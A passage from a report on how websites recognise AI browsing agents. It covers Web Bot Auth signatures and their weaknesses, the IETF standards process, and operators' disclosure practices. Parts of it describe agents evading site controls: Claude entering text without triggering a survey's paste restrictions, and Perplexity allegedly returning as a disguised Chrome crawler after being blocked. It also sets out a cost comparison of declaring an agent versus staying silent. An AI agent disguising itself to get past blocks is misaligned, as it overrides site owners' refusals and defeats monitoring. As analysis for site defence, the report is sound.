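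Agents are also changing, sometimes for reasons other than avoiding detection. Some menus open only when the pointer hovers over them, so a developer who wants an agent to work on more sites has a reason to make it act more like a person. Defences that look for a single behaviour are especially likely to stop working as agents change. The survey researchers had restricted copying and pasting, but Claude entered text without producing paste signals or ordinary keyboard signals, so the restrictions didn't affect it.

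Lee and Elmore hope to make it too expensive for bot developers to imitate a person over many pages. Working at human speed does cost money when every session occupies a browser and a language model. Someone who runs three hundred sessions pays that cost three hundred times, while a traveller who wants one flight would hardly notice it. But the imitation has to be developed only once, and if someone builds it into a harness that anyone can download, other operators get it for free.

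## How a signed agent identity works and what it proves

An operator that wants websites to recognise its agent has to worry about impostors, because any program can copy a declaration of identity. If shops start giving Muse a smoother checkout, people who run scrapers will have a good reason to pass them off as Muse.

Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs each request in a way that no one else can. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests in October. The signature only ties a request to a web address, so the site still has to work out who is behind that address and whether the user agreed to what the agent is doing.

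### Why names and address lists fall short

Most agents that identify themselves do it with a User-Agent header, a published list of IP addresses or both. The header is easy to copy. An agent may also need to use it to pass for an ordinary browser so that pages display properly, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF working group's current draft of Web Bot Auth.

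An IP address is harder to fake, but most operators rent their servers from a cloud platform. The platform and the operator both publish the addresses, but neither list proves who is renting a particular server today. When the operator moves on, another customer may get the address. Rijo reckons a site's list of trusted addresses is out of date a week after someone writes it. An operator can buy its own addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the addresses may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. None of this helps identify a local agent, which uses its user's home IP address.

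An agent could instead agree on a password with each site. That can work between a few partners, but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web. If the operator used one password everywhere, any site could pose as the agent on all the others.

### Signing with one key and checking with another

Public-key signatures avoid the password problem because a website can check an agent's signatures without being able to make them. The operator's software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. It uses the private key and a text to produce a signature, a string of seemingly random characters. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that text, and the check fails if even one letter has changed. There is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the private key from the public one.

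The draft's examples use RSA, which one version of Privacy Pass also uses, and a newer method called Ed25519. A powerful quantum computer could forge signatures made with either. *Upgrading Fediverse Cryptography* (Prodromou, 2026) describes renewed concern about such algorithms after the US National Security Agency urged a move to quantum-resistant ones.

Signing a whole web request would be fragile, because proxies between the agent and the site may add or reorder headers. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published in February 2024 as RFC 9421, gets around this. The signer chooses which parts of the request to sign and lists them in a header, and the standard sets out how both sides write those parts down as text. Web Bot Auth adds rules about what an agent must sign and where a site can find its key:

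1. The operator generates a key pair and keeps the private key on its own servers.
2. It publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed path on its domain (`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`).
3. For each request, the agent's software writes out the chosen parts, signs the resulting text and attaches the signature.
4. The site reads the operator's address from the request and fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
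5. The site writes out the same parts of the request it received and checks the signature against them with the public key.

The site and the operator don't need to have dealt with each other before. A company that sits in front of many sites, such as Cloudflare, can do the last two steps for all of them.

### A signed request, line by line

Suppose the traveller in Lyon uses a cloud agent whose operator owns the domain agent.example. At 9:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the agent opens the airline's page of flights to Lisbon. The request might look like this:

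```
GET /flights/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1796115600;expires=1796115660
    ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:bm90LWEtcmVhbC1zaWduYXR1cmU=:
```

Signature-Agent gives the address where the airline can find the key, Signature-Input lists what the agent signed and on what terms, and Signature holds the signature itself. The one here is a placeholder, since a real Ed25519 signature takes 88 characters. Signature-Input is really one long line, with these parts:

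| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `sig1` | Links the three headers, because a request can carry several signatures |
| `@method`, `@authority`, `@path` | Cover the type of request (GET), the site's name and the page |
| `signature-agent` | Covers the operator's address, so that nobody can swap in another |
| `created`, `expires` | Set the period of validity, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, one minute) |
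| `keyid` | Picks out the right key in the directory, using a code computed from the key |
| `tag` | Marks the signature as one made for Web Bot Auth |

From these, the agent's software builds the text that it signs:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": airline.example
"@path": /flights/lisbon
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1")
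    ;created=1796115600;expires=1796115660
    ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The airline rebuilds this text from the request it received, rather than getting it from the agent. If someone had changed "lisbon" to "porto" on the way, the airline's version would differ from the agent's and the check would fail. The last entry, again a single line in practice, repeats the terms from Signature-Input, so extending the deadline would also make the check fail.

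This agent signed more than the draft requires. Only the operator's address and either the site's name or the page's full address are mandatory. The method, the path and any search terms after the path are optional.

The draft also doesn't require agents to sign the body of a request, which is where a browser usually puts the contents of a form. An agent can cover the body by signing a digest, a short code computed from it. Meunier and Major decided against requiring this because most automated requests have no body, and an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. That choice is sensible for crawlers but less suitable for agents that buy things. When an agent books a trip, the passenger's name and travel dates would normally be in the body, so without a digest the signature doesn't cover them.

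### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that someone with a private key matching a public key on agent.example signed the listed parts of this request and set the signature to be valid from 9:00 to 9:01. The times come from the signer's own clock.

Fetching the directory over an encrypted connection shows the airline that whoever controls agent.example vouches for the key, but not which company owns the domain. Meunier and Major stress that whoever controls it may be dishonest, or may not be the well-known party. A criminal could register a domain that resembles Meta's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The airline still needs a list of domains it trusts, either its own or someone else's, and who should keep such lists is disputed.

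The airline also learns nothing from the signature about the traveller or what the traveller allowed. The operator's software signs whatever request the agent makes. The signature is therefore valid even if the agent buys a €380 fare after the traveller set a €200 limit, or if hidden text on a web page has hijacked the agent.

The signature doesn't identify the language model. An operator could switch models and keep the same key. The operator could also let a person take over the remote browser for a few minutes, and that person's requests would be signed with the same key as the agent's.

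A valid signature isn't evidence of good intentions, since an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new domain and start again. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, and say that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. It therefore helps sites trust well-behaved agents much more than it helps them block bad ones. The airline can remember that agent.example has behaved well for six months, and an impostor can't claim that record. Sites can limit the damage from operators that switch domains by giving new domains little trust at first.

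In the draft, Meunier and Major also say that a site operator learns nothing from a missing signature, not even whether the visitor is software.

### Borrowed names

At a working-group meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can copy a public key and put it on their own domain (IETF minutes, 2025). Copying the key alone achieves little, since the copier can't sign with it, but a related trick could still fool a careless site. Suppose a scraper publishes its own key on scraper.example, and the airline stores it. The scraper then signs a request with that key but gives its address as agent.example. If the airline searches its stored keys by the code in `keyid` alone, it finds the scraper's key, the check succeeds, and the airline attributes the request to agent.example.

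The real operator couldn't detect or stop this, because the airline would never have opened the operator's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key as a pair. It also recommends that operators sign the directory with each key in it, so a site can tell an original directory from a copy.

### Copied signatures

Encryption hides a signature from most of the network, but the airline's site and any proxies it uses still receive it. Someone who can read their logs could copy the signature and send it again, which is called a replay. They could use the copy to pose as the agent at the airline until the signature expires, but not at a bank, because the signed text contains the airline's name. If the agent had signed only the required minimum, the copy would work for any page on the airline's site and with any form contents.

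One defence against copied signatures is to sign more of the request, so that a copy works for fewer requests. Another is to make signatures expire sooner. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. A site can also ask the agent to include a random value, called a nonce, and reject any value it has seen before. This only works if all the site's servers share a record of used values and can update it instantly. Cloudflare doesn't run such checks, which is why it wants signatures to expire so quickly.

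Web connections compress repeated headers, so an agent that reuses one signature sends less data than one that makes a new signature each time. Meunier and Major advise against reusing signatures because a thief who stole one could reuse it too.

### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the private key can sign any number of new requests, to any site, in the operator's name. The operator's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory and publish a new one. The directory's address stays the same, so sites that trusted the operator before still recognise it.

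After an operator removes a stolen key from its directory, the key keeps working at each site until that site refreshes its copy of the directory. Sites keep copies to avoid fetching the directory for every request. The sample directory in the draft lets them keep a copy for a day, and the operator has no way to warn them sooner. Sites also must not discard their copy just because the directory is unreachable, since one outage would then cancel an honest operator's keys everywhere. A thief who could keep the directory offline might therefore be able to use the key for longer.

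Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only defence that acts faster. That is true against a thief who has copied signatures, but a thief who has the key can make new ones. Setting an expiry date on keys would do more to limit the damage, and the key in the sample directory expires after 30 days.

### One key for all of an operator's users

When the flat-hunter's cloud agent opens three hundred sessions on a lettings site, each request can carry a valid signature from the agent's operator. Requests from the agent's other users can carry the same signature, so the site can't tell from the signatures whether the sessions belong to one person or three hundred. It can limit the operator's total requests, but then the flat-hunter uses up other people's share of the limit.

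This is partly deliberate. Meunier and Major warn that if each person had their own key, sites could use it to track them, so they suggest that a key represent a company, a role or a piece of software. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID would restore some of the information that the shared key leaves out.

The draft discourages operators from using one key for unrelated agents. This advice is harder to follow for services that host other companies' agents. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, signs browser traffic with a single service key, although Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers. Until then, one customer's bad behavior can damage the reputation of the others.

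Two companies can also sign the same request, one as the maker of the agent and the other as the host of its browser. The host's signature can cover the maker's, which shows that the host passed on a request that already carried the maker's signature, but not that the maker authorised the host to act. The draft leaves that kind of delegation to later work.

### Local agents and the operator's key

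A cloud agent's operator can keep the private key on its own servers, but the maker of a browser extension can't do the same if the extension has to sign requests on users' laptops. If every copy contained the private key, anyone who installed the extension could extract it and sign as the maker.

The extension could send each request to the maker's servers for signing. That would keep the key safe, but the maker would learn which sites its users visit. The maker would also have to make sure that users weren't getting signatures for a scraper.

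Each copy of the extension could instead generate its own key, and the maker could publish all the public keys. For a popular product, the directory would have millions of entries, but the draft advises sites to limit the number of keys they accept. This would also come close to giving each person a key. Meunier and Major recommend a unique key pair for each automated client and warn against keys tied to individuals, but a client with only one user can't follow both recommendations, because its unique key is tied to that user.

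The draft has no specific answer to this. For now, Web Bot Auth suits cloud agents much better than local ones. Sites can already recognise cloud agents most easily from technical traces, so signing will do more to prevent impersonation than to reveal agents that sites would otherwise miss.

### The Signature Agent Card

A domain name and a key don't tell a site what an agent is for or whom to contact about it. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish these details in a file called a Signature Agent Card. It can include the key or the address of the key directory. The main descriptive fields are these, with values from the draft's example:

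| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `client_name` | Name of the agent or crawler | Example Bot |
| `contacts` | Ways to reach the operator | A support email address |
| `trigger` | Whether a user started the request | "fetcher" (the alternative is "crawler") |
| `purpose` | What the operator will use the data for | "tdm", or text and data mining |
| `rate-expectation` | How many requests a site should expect | 10 a second on average, 100 at most |
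| `rate-control` | How a site can slow the agent down | 429, the web's code for "too many requests" |
| `rfc9309-compliance` | Which robots.txt instructions the agent follows | Allow, Disallow and others |

The contact address may be the most useful field, since a shop that received many faulty orders could write to someone who could stop them. The expected rate would also help a small site notice problems, since it could compare the traffic it received with the operator's forecast.

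However, operators write their own cards, and nobody checks them. A signature on a card can show who published it, but not whether the stated purpose is true. A card must contain at least one field, but every field is optional, except that a card must include its own address if a site uses that address to find it. Unlike the agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed, the Signature Agent Card describes the whole service, so it is the same whether the agent is reading a museum's opening hours or spending €380.

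The fields also reflect the needs of crawlers more than those of AI agents. The two values of `trigger` separate activity a user requested from automatic scanning, but don't distinguish reading a page from making a purchase on it. The formats for both rate fields and most of the proposal's privacy section are still marked "TODO".

Guerreiro and colleagues also describe registries, lists of cards that anyone could publish and sites could use to find agents. Their draft expires on 12 December 2026 unless they renew it.

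### From proposal to working-group draft

Cloudflare published the idea on 15 May 2025, and its employee Thibault Meunier submitted the first draft to the IETF that month. Sandor Major of Google joined later. The IETF (2025) agenda for a first discussion that July included talks from Cloudflare, the BBC, OpenAI, two Google teams and the web-hosting company Vercel.

The IETF formed a working group on 23 October 2025. Its charter, in *WG Action* (2025), covers both crawlers and AI agents that act for users. It excludes verifying the user, rating the reputation of bots and detecting bots that don't take part. An earlier version, *DRAFT Charter*, put the user out of scope only "for now". It also said the design shouldn't create new "choke points" around the identity of automated clients. The final charter instead asks the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

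The charter gave the group until April 2026 to send the signing method and a way to convey more information about bots to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, and until August to send operational advice.

The group fell behind almost at once. At the Montréal meeting, less than two weeks after it formed, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted to understand the problem before discussing drafts. Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations and returned to discussing the group's purpose.

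Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a method that uses fewer resources. The visitor proves its identity when it opens the encrypted connection, but the proof applies only to that connection, which ends at the first proxy that decrypts the traffic. A Web Bot Auth signature is part of the request, so a proxy can pass it on to the site.

The group was still discussing use cases in April 2026, when its first documents were due, according to IETF (2026) slides for a meeting that month. It had missed all three deadlines and gone about ten months without a document of its own when it adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September.

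Companies began deploying signed agents before the standard was finished, and some of their software still follows early drafts. Those drafts put the operator's address in Signature-Agent as plain text, without a label such as `sig1`. The current draft lets sites accept both forms.

Flanagan calls identifying AI agents a recurring theme of IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026, and describes discussions in two other working groups. One works on OAuth, which lets people give software limited access to their accounts, and the other works on the identity of software running across several systems. A separate session, AUDIT, dealt with delegation and tracing what agents do, which Web Bot Auth leaves out. That work is at an earlier stage. The session's agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover.

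As of early December, the latest draft of Web Bot Auth appears to be Meunier and Major's 1 September version. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and it must pass the steering group's review before the IETF can publish it as a standard.

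## How often agents announce themselves, and how websites treat those that do

Operators can identify their agents before the standard is finished, either by signing requests under the current draft or by sending a distinctive name. OpenAI was signing ChatGPT Agent's requests by August 2025, and Google and Meta began partial trials in 2026. Most operators do less than that, and some have a reason to limit how much they identify their agents because of how websites treat the agents they recognise.

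### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the widest survey, records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025, rather than test results. Staufer, Feng and colleagues read documentation, websites and published papers, tried demos where they could, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

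For 21 of the 30 products, the team found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI. This count doesn't show how many products hide from websites, because the category also covers disclosure to the people who use or talk to an agent, and a developer may disclose something without documenting it. Thirteen of the products are business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the company that deploys the agent.

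Of the 30 products in the Index, seven had published stable User-Agent names and IP address ranges, which a website can use to check a visitor. Six used headers like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses. At least 17 fell into neither group. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests.

Staufer and colleagues describe the Chrome-like products as mimicking human traffic. That is fair for some of them, such as Browser Use, which openly advertised getting past anti-bot systems and browsing "like a human". It is less fair for an agent that works inside its user's own copy of Chrome, because the header then correctly identifies the browser, though it omits the agent.

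The survey is also nearly a year old, and both Muse and Dots launched after it closed.

### Google's and Meta's trials

On 20 March 2026, Google added Google-Agent to its list of User-Agent names and published IP address ranges for user-triggered agents, according to its *Changelog*. It added instructions for checking signatures on 4 May. Google is testing signatures on some AI agents that run on its own infrastructure, as Search Engine Land reported, and doesn't yet sign every request those agents make. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and User-Agent names as well, because systems and policies built over decades rely on them.

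Jérôme Segura, who heads threat research at the bot-management company DataDome, reported on 30 October that Meta had been signing some requests from Muse and from a search crawler, Meta-WebIndexer, since around 12 October. Until then, according to Rijo, Muse had not identified itself to sites at all. Segura said the number of signed requests was growing but still relatively small, and he gave no count or percentage. Meta had not announced the change, and at the end of October its public documentation still described only checks based on IP addresses. Segura described the signing as "testing", and Meta's plans for it are unknown.

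A site can't yet treat a missing signature as a sign of an impostor, even when a visitor claims to be Muse or Google-Agent.

Some well-known products haven't got that far. The blog No Hacks lists xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot Actions among visitors that don't declare themselves.

### Who obeys robots.txt

Declaring an identity and following a site's rules are separate choices. Nearly every site has some rules. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 94 percent of the sites in a monthly survey of millions had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction.

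The developers of six products in the AI Agent Index state that their crawlers obey robots.txt. But TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, the best available measurement, found that 13.26 percent of requests from AI bots bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier 3.3 percent. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge these bots, and its figure mixes crawlers with programs that fetch a page to answer a question. Because the figure is a share of all requests, not just those for forbidden pages, it would have risen if many sites had added prohibitions during those months, even if no bot had changed its behaviour.

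Whether fetchers obey robots.txt depends on the company. Google-Agent ignores the file, and Google reasons that Chrome doesn't check it either when a person types in an address. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's Claude-User respect it, according to Search Engine Journal. Those are stated policies, but Cloudflare has tested ChatGPT-User and found that it stopped when a site's robots.txt disallowed it.

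There is much less evidence about AI agents that click and fill in forms. Staufer and colleagues found that agents carrying out tasks for users often ignore robots.txt, but they relied on what developers had written. For 16 of the 30 products, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of access. A site owner who bans bots in robots.txt therefore has little basis for predicting what an agent will do.

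### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known accusation of disguise is *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, which Cloudflare published on 4 August 2025. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had forbidden its two declared programs in robots.txt and blocked both with firewall rules.

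To investigate, the team bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily have discovered. It forbade all automated access in robots.txt and added firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared programs. When the team then asked Perplexity about the domains, its answers described their contents in detail.

Cloudflare reports that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests arrived with a header identifying the sender as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched between networks. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this undeclared program, across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. It used network signals and machine learning to fingerprint the undeclared program.

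For comparison, the team put the same questions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. When the team replaced the prohibition with a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no follow-up visits came under another name.

Perplexity denied the accusation and attributed much of the traffic to other Browserbase customers. This mainly challenges Cloudflare's traffic estimate, because Cloudflare had to infer who sent those requests. It is a much weaker explanation for the visits to the new domains, since unrelated Browserbase customers had no reason to visit sites that nobody knew about. Perplexity's answers also became vaguer after Cloudflare blocked the undeclared visitor, which suggests that the earlier answers depended on its visits.

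Perplexity's other defence, that its assistant fetches pages only at a user's request, is stronger. Cloudflare prompted the visits by asking Perplexity questions, so the test didn't catch a crawler collecting pages in bulk. Google-Agent also ignores robots.txt when acting for a user, and does so openly. Returning to a site posing as Chrome after its firewall has blocked the agent by name is harder to defend, because the site has already refused that particular agent.

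### What Cloudflare's signed-agent programme offers

Later that month Cloudflare introduced a programme for agents that identify themselves. Lee's *The age of agents* lists three conditions for a "signed agent". End users, rather than one company, must generally direct the agent. The platform that runs its browser must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, using signatures Cloudflare can validate. The agent must also comply with Cloudflare's signed-agent policy. Operators apply through a form on Cloudflare's dashboard.

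The first members of the category were ChatGPT Agent, the cloud browser companies Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Cloudflare's own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, also joined.

Cloudflare keeps a separate list of "verified bots", which work for one company, and the same software can be involved in both lists. Browser Rendering doesn't qualify because its customers decide where it goes, but a security scanner that runs on it does, because one team directs the scanner and gives it its own signature.

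Cloudflare lists each member agent in a public directory, with a page showing the agent's traffic, and puts it in a category that larger customers can write rules about. Membership doesn't guarantee access, because a site can use the category to block signed agents as easily as to admit them. Lee also mentions that Browser Rendering, which signs its requests, always gets a bot score of 1, the lowest on Cloudflare's scale and the score for traffic most certain to be automated. A site that blocks all low-scoring requests would block Browser Rendering too, unless the owner had made an exception.

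The advantage isn't obvious in tests either. In the Lille experiments of early 2026, Cloudflare's Turnstile never finished checking ChatGPT Agent, although the agent had been in the programme since its launch.

Sites that don't use Cloudflare can still verify signatures. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers, and any site can fetch an operator's key and verify signatures itself.

### Open doors, fees and refusals

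Businesses have no common response to agents. Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (2026) counted three types in November, and news reports from October describe responses ranging from partnership to paid access to outright refusal.

The Verge collected many of the following cases, which Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have partnered with Meta so that Muse can shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. Yelp admits only agents covered by its paid data licensing programme. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts, citing security. Amazon has blocked Muse, and users report that Grok and Dots can't use its site either.

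News publishers had already moved towards approved lists. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that by June, Reuters and Time were blocking AI bots by default and letting in only crawlers they had approved. A crawler has to be recognisable to be approved, so declaring itself helps, but only if the publisher then approves it.

Websites made few of these decisions because an agent had identified itself. Amazon blocked Muse in September even though Muse did not yet identify itself. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no User-Agent name that Amazon could list in robots.txt. Meta's retail partnerships and the first signed requests both came in the following weeks. Meta may have started signing requests so that shops that had agreed to admit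 Muse could recognise it, but it hasn't explained why.

Other refusals are accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes deliberate and security-related blocks from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper. A D3 Research study, reported by CMOtech Asia, found that websites often group agents acting for customers with services that collect content. A signature could help prevent that sort of mistake, but it would not change a deliberate refusal such as Delta's.

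Meta responds to the refusals by arguing that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that some refusals may be bargaining positions, since Yelp has in effect published a price. Bans are also hard to enforce. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that in early December, eBay and other businesses were still drafting policies against agents while some users found ways around them.

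### What an honest header cost in Bamberg

The closest measurement of how often websites block recognisable automation comes from Gundelach and colleagues at the University of Bamberg, who found that leading sites blocked headless Chromium about twice as often as three other browser set-ups. They tested plain automation rather than declared AI agents, but headless Chromium is similarly recognisable because its headers contain the word "HeadlessChrome".

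The researchers could compare all the set-ups on 6,936 sites. Of these, 772 blocked only headless Chromium, and 14 blocked only Chromium running with a visible window. About three-quarters of the sites that blocked only the headless version let it in once the researchers changed its headers. The headless browser therefore lost access to roughly one site in twelve because its headers described it accurately.

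A site that rejects an anonymous headless browser might still accept a signed agent from a company it knows. The visits also came from data-centre addresses in one European location and went only to home pages, so the figures are weak evidence of how sites handle logins or checkouts. They also leave out sites that let the browser in but showed it a worse page. Even so, the test shows that sites penalised the browser for a true statement that any program could have removed with a small edit.

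Many more sites check for automation than block it. Of the sites the team successfully scanned, 46 percent checked for at least one unambiguous sign of automation.

### When declaring pays

Suppose an operator's agent has 100 tasks, each on a different site. If the agent declares itself, some sites refuse it. If it doesn't, some sites detect it and refuse it for that reason. The invented numbers below show how many tasks the agent completes.

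| Sites that refuse declared agents | Silent agents that sites detect | Errands completed if it declares | Errands completed if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 15 percent | 40 | 85 |
| 5 percent | 15 percent | 95 | 85 |
| 60 percent | 70 percent | 40 | 30 |

If r is the refusal rate and q is the detection rate, a declared agent completes a share 1 − r of its tasks and a silent one completes 1 − q, so declaring helps only when r is smaller than q. In the first row, users would soon notice that the silent agent completes more tasks. Operators that declare their agents would lose customers or stop declaring, and sites would receive much the same agents as before but know less about them.

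An operator that gets caught can also lose more than the current errand. After its test, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler's fingerprint to a blocking rule available to every customer, including those on free plans. If an operator loses k further errands each time it is detected, declaring is the better choice when r is smaller than q(1 + k). In the first row, k would have to be more than 3. A large company that expects to deal with the same shops for years might well lose that many errands, but someone who can start again under a new name wouldn't.

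The comparison helps explain which agents have begun to sign. ChatGPT Agent, Muse and the Google agents in the trial all run on their operators' servers, where sites can detect them fairly easily, so they lose little by declaring. A local agent that looks like its user's browser loses much more, because its q is close to zero. It has a reason to declare only if almost no sites refuse it or if declaring brings benefits such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a simpler checkout.

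There is some evidence that websites can more easily refuse a bot that identifies itself. According to Calvano, the number of sites naming GPTBot in robots.txt rose from zero to 578,000 within months after OpenAI documented it in 2023, though some of those sites may have named it to allow it. In the Davis tests, Cloudflare's free controls blocked only one agent, Manus, which identifies itself.

OpenAI kept using the name GPTBot even though it made the crawler easy to block, so the risk of being blocked doesn't always stop operators from identifying themselves. OpenAI has a reputation to protect and can negotiate with publishers. Small operators have neither advantage, so they are probably under more pressure to stay anonymous.

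Because each request carries its own signature, an operator can decide site by site whether to sign. It could sign requests to shops that have agreed to admit its agent and not sign requests to shops that refuse it, which would leave the shops that most want to keep agents out with the least information about them.

Better detection and better treatment both give agents more reason to declare themselves, but sites directly control only the treatment. A shop that wants agents to declare themselves can promise that a declared agent will do at least as well as an undeclared one. Amazon has little reason to promise this to a rival's shopping agent, and a publisher that depends on advertising has little reason to promise it to any agent.

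### Who decides which agents count

For agents to benefit from declaring themselves, somebody has to tell sites which declared agents deserve better treatment. Critics worry that a few infrastructure companies will make that decision for most of the web.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* approves of the signatures but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To join Cloudflare's list of signed agents, an operator has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and it can be removed if its traffic becomes inactive. The post acknowledges that these conditions make the list more trustworthy for the businesses that rely on it. They also put newcomers at a disadvantage, since a new agent may need to be listed to access enough sites to reach the minimum. Cloudflare also runs its own cloud browser, which it added to the signed-agent category the day it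 announced the category.

The Perplexity dispute shows the extent of this power. Cloudflare investigated the complaint, decided that Perplexity was responsible and changed a rule that customers around the world use. The evidence from the test domains was good, but Perplexity could not appeal to a neutral body.

Green (2026) warns in *AI Bot Management* that the company delivering a site's pages may be blocking bots without the knowledge of the team responsible for the site's search traffic. The Bamberg results fit that warning, as Gundelach and colleagues found that blocking was associated with a site's provider and not with its popularity. Of the sites on Cloudflare, 37.0 percent were inaccessible to at least one of the four browser set-ups, compared with 26.4 percent of those on Akamai and 5.1 percent of those on Google's infrastructure. Sites with more trouble from bots may choose Cloudflare,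 so its default settings don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that the protocol itself gives Cloudflare no special role, since any site can check a signature without permission. The working group's *DRAFT Charter* warned about choke points and asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and new sites. The approved charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, is milder but still requires the group's operational advice to cover effects on the openness of the web.

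The charter excludes reputation, so the IETF won't decide which agents are reputable. That leaves the decision to those who have the data, such as Cloudflare, which has more than most. Agent Community would like a neutral directory and standard ways for agents to state their purpose and provide receipts. The directory would make new agents easier to find, but small shops would still have to decide whether to trust operators they had never heard of, and many would probably keep leaving that decision to their infrastructure providers.

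## What identification reveals about the agent's user

A site that recognises an agent may also learn something about the person who sent it. An employer or broadband provider may too, by watching the user's internet connection. It can't read encrypted pages, but it can see when data moves, how much, and between which machines. Advertising networks, data brokers and others with records from several sites can try to work out which visits came from the same user.

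### What an agent's clicks give away

An agent often has more information about its user than its task requires, especially if it can read the user's email. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this information reaches a shop. In one example, a user wants affordable glucose test strips, and the user's messages mention diabetes, a divorce and an income of $1,000 a month. The agent needs the information about the diabetes. The shop has no need to learn about the divorce, but the agent could reveal it by typing "for recently divorced women" into the search box, or just by clicking on divorce-party supplies.

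Researchers tested Browser Use and AutoGen, each running three OpenAI models, on 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay. Over 1,080 runs, the agents revealed facts about the user that were irrelevant to the task about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through what they typed. Instructions in the prompt didn't fix this oversharing and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started helped more and raised the agents' success rate by up to 17.9 percent.

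A real shop would probably infer less about the user than these counts suggest. The researchers deliberately filled the prompts with personal details, and the language model that judged each action had a list of facts to look for, which a shop wouldn't have. Someone who clicks on divorce-party supplies may also be buying for a friend. Because agents did all the runs, the results don't show whether people reveal less when they shop for themselves. But the shop records the same clicks whether or not the agent declares itself, so not declaring itself doesn't protect the user from this kind of leak.

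### Recognising the model

An agent's behaviour can also show which language model is making its decisions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a site that already knew its visitor was an agent could identify the model. They ran 14 models on two sets of Wikipedia questions and two sets of Amazon shopping tasks. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, and they condensed each visit into 41 measures, such as the average pause between clicks.

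The headline result, an F1 score of 0.96, is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. Averaged over all 14 models, the score was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks, which is still about ten times better than guessing.

Every model in those tests used Midscene.js, a harness that shows the model only screenshots. The team then ran six of the models with Browser Use, which also gives the model text from the page. The ranges below cover one set of questions and one set of shopping tasks. Guessing would score about 0.17.

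| Classifier trained on | F1 on Midscene.js visits | F1 on Browser Use visits |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

The classifier therefore learns how a model behaves in a particular harness. To recognise models, a site needs examples from every harness its visitors use, collected on its own pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia visits scored only 0.30 on Amazon.

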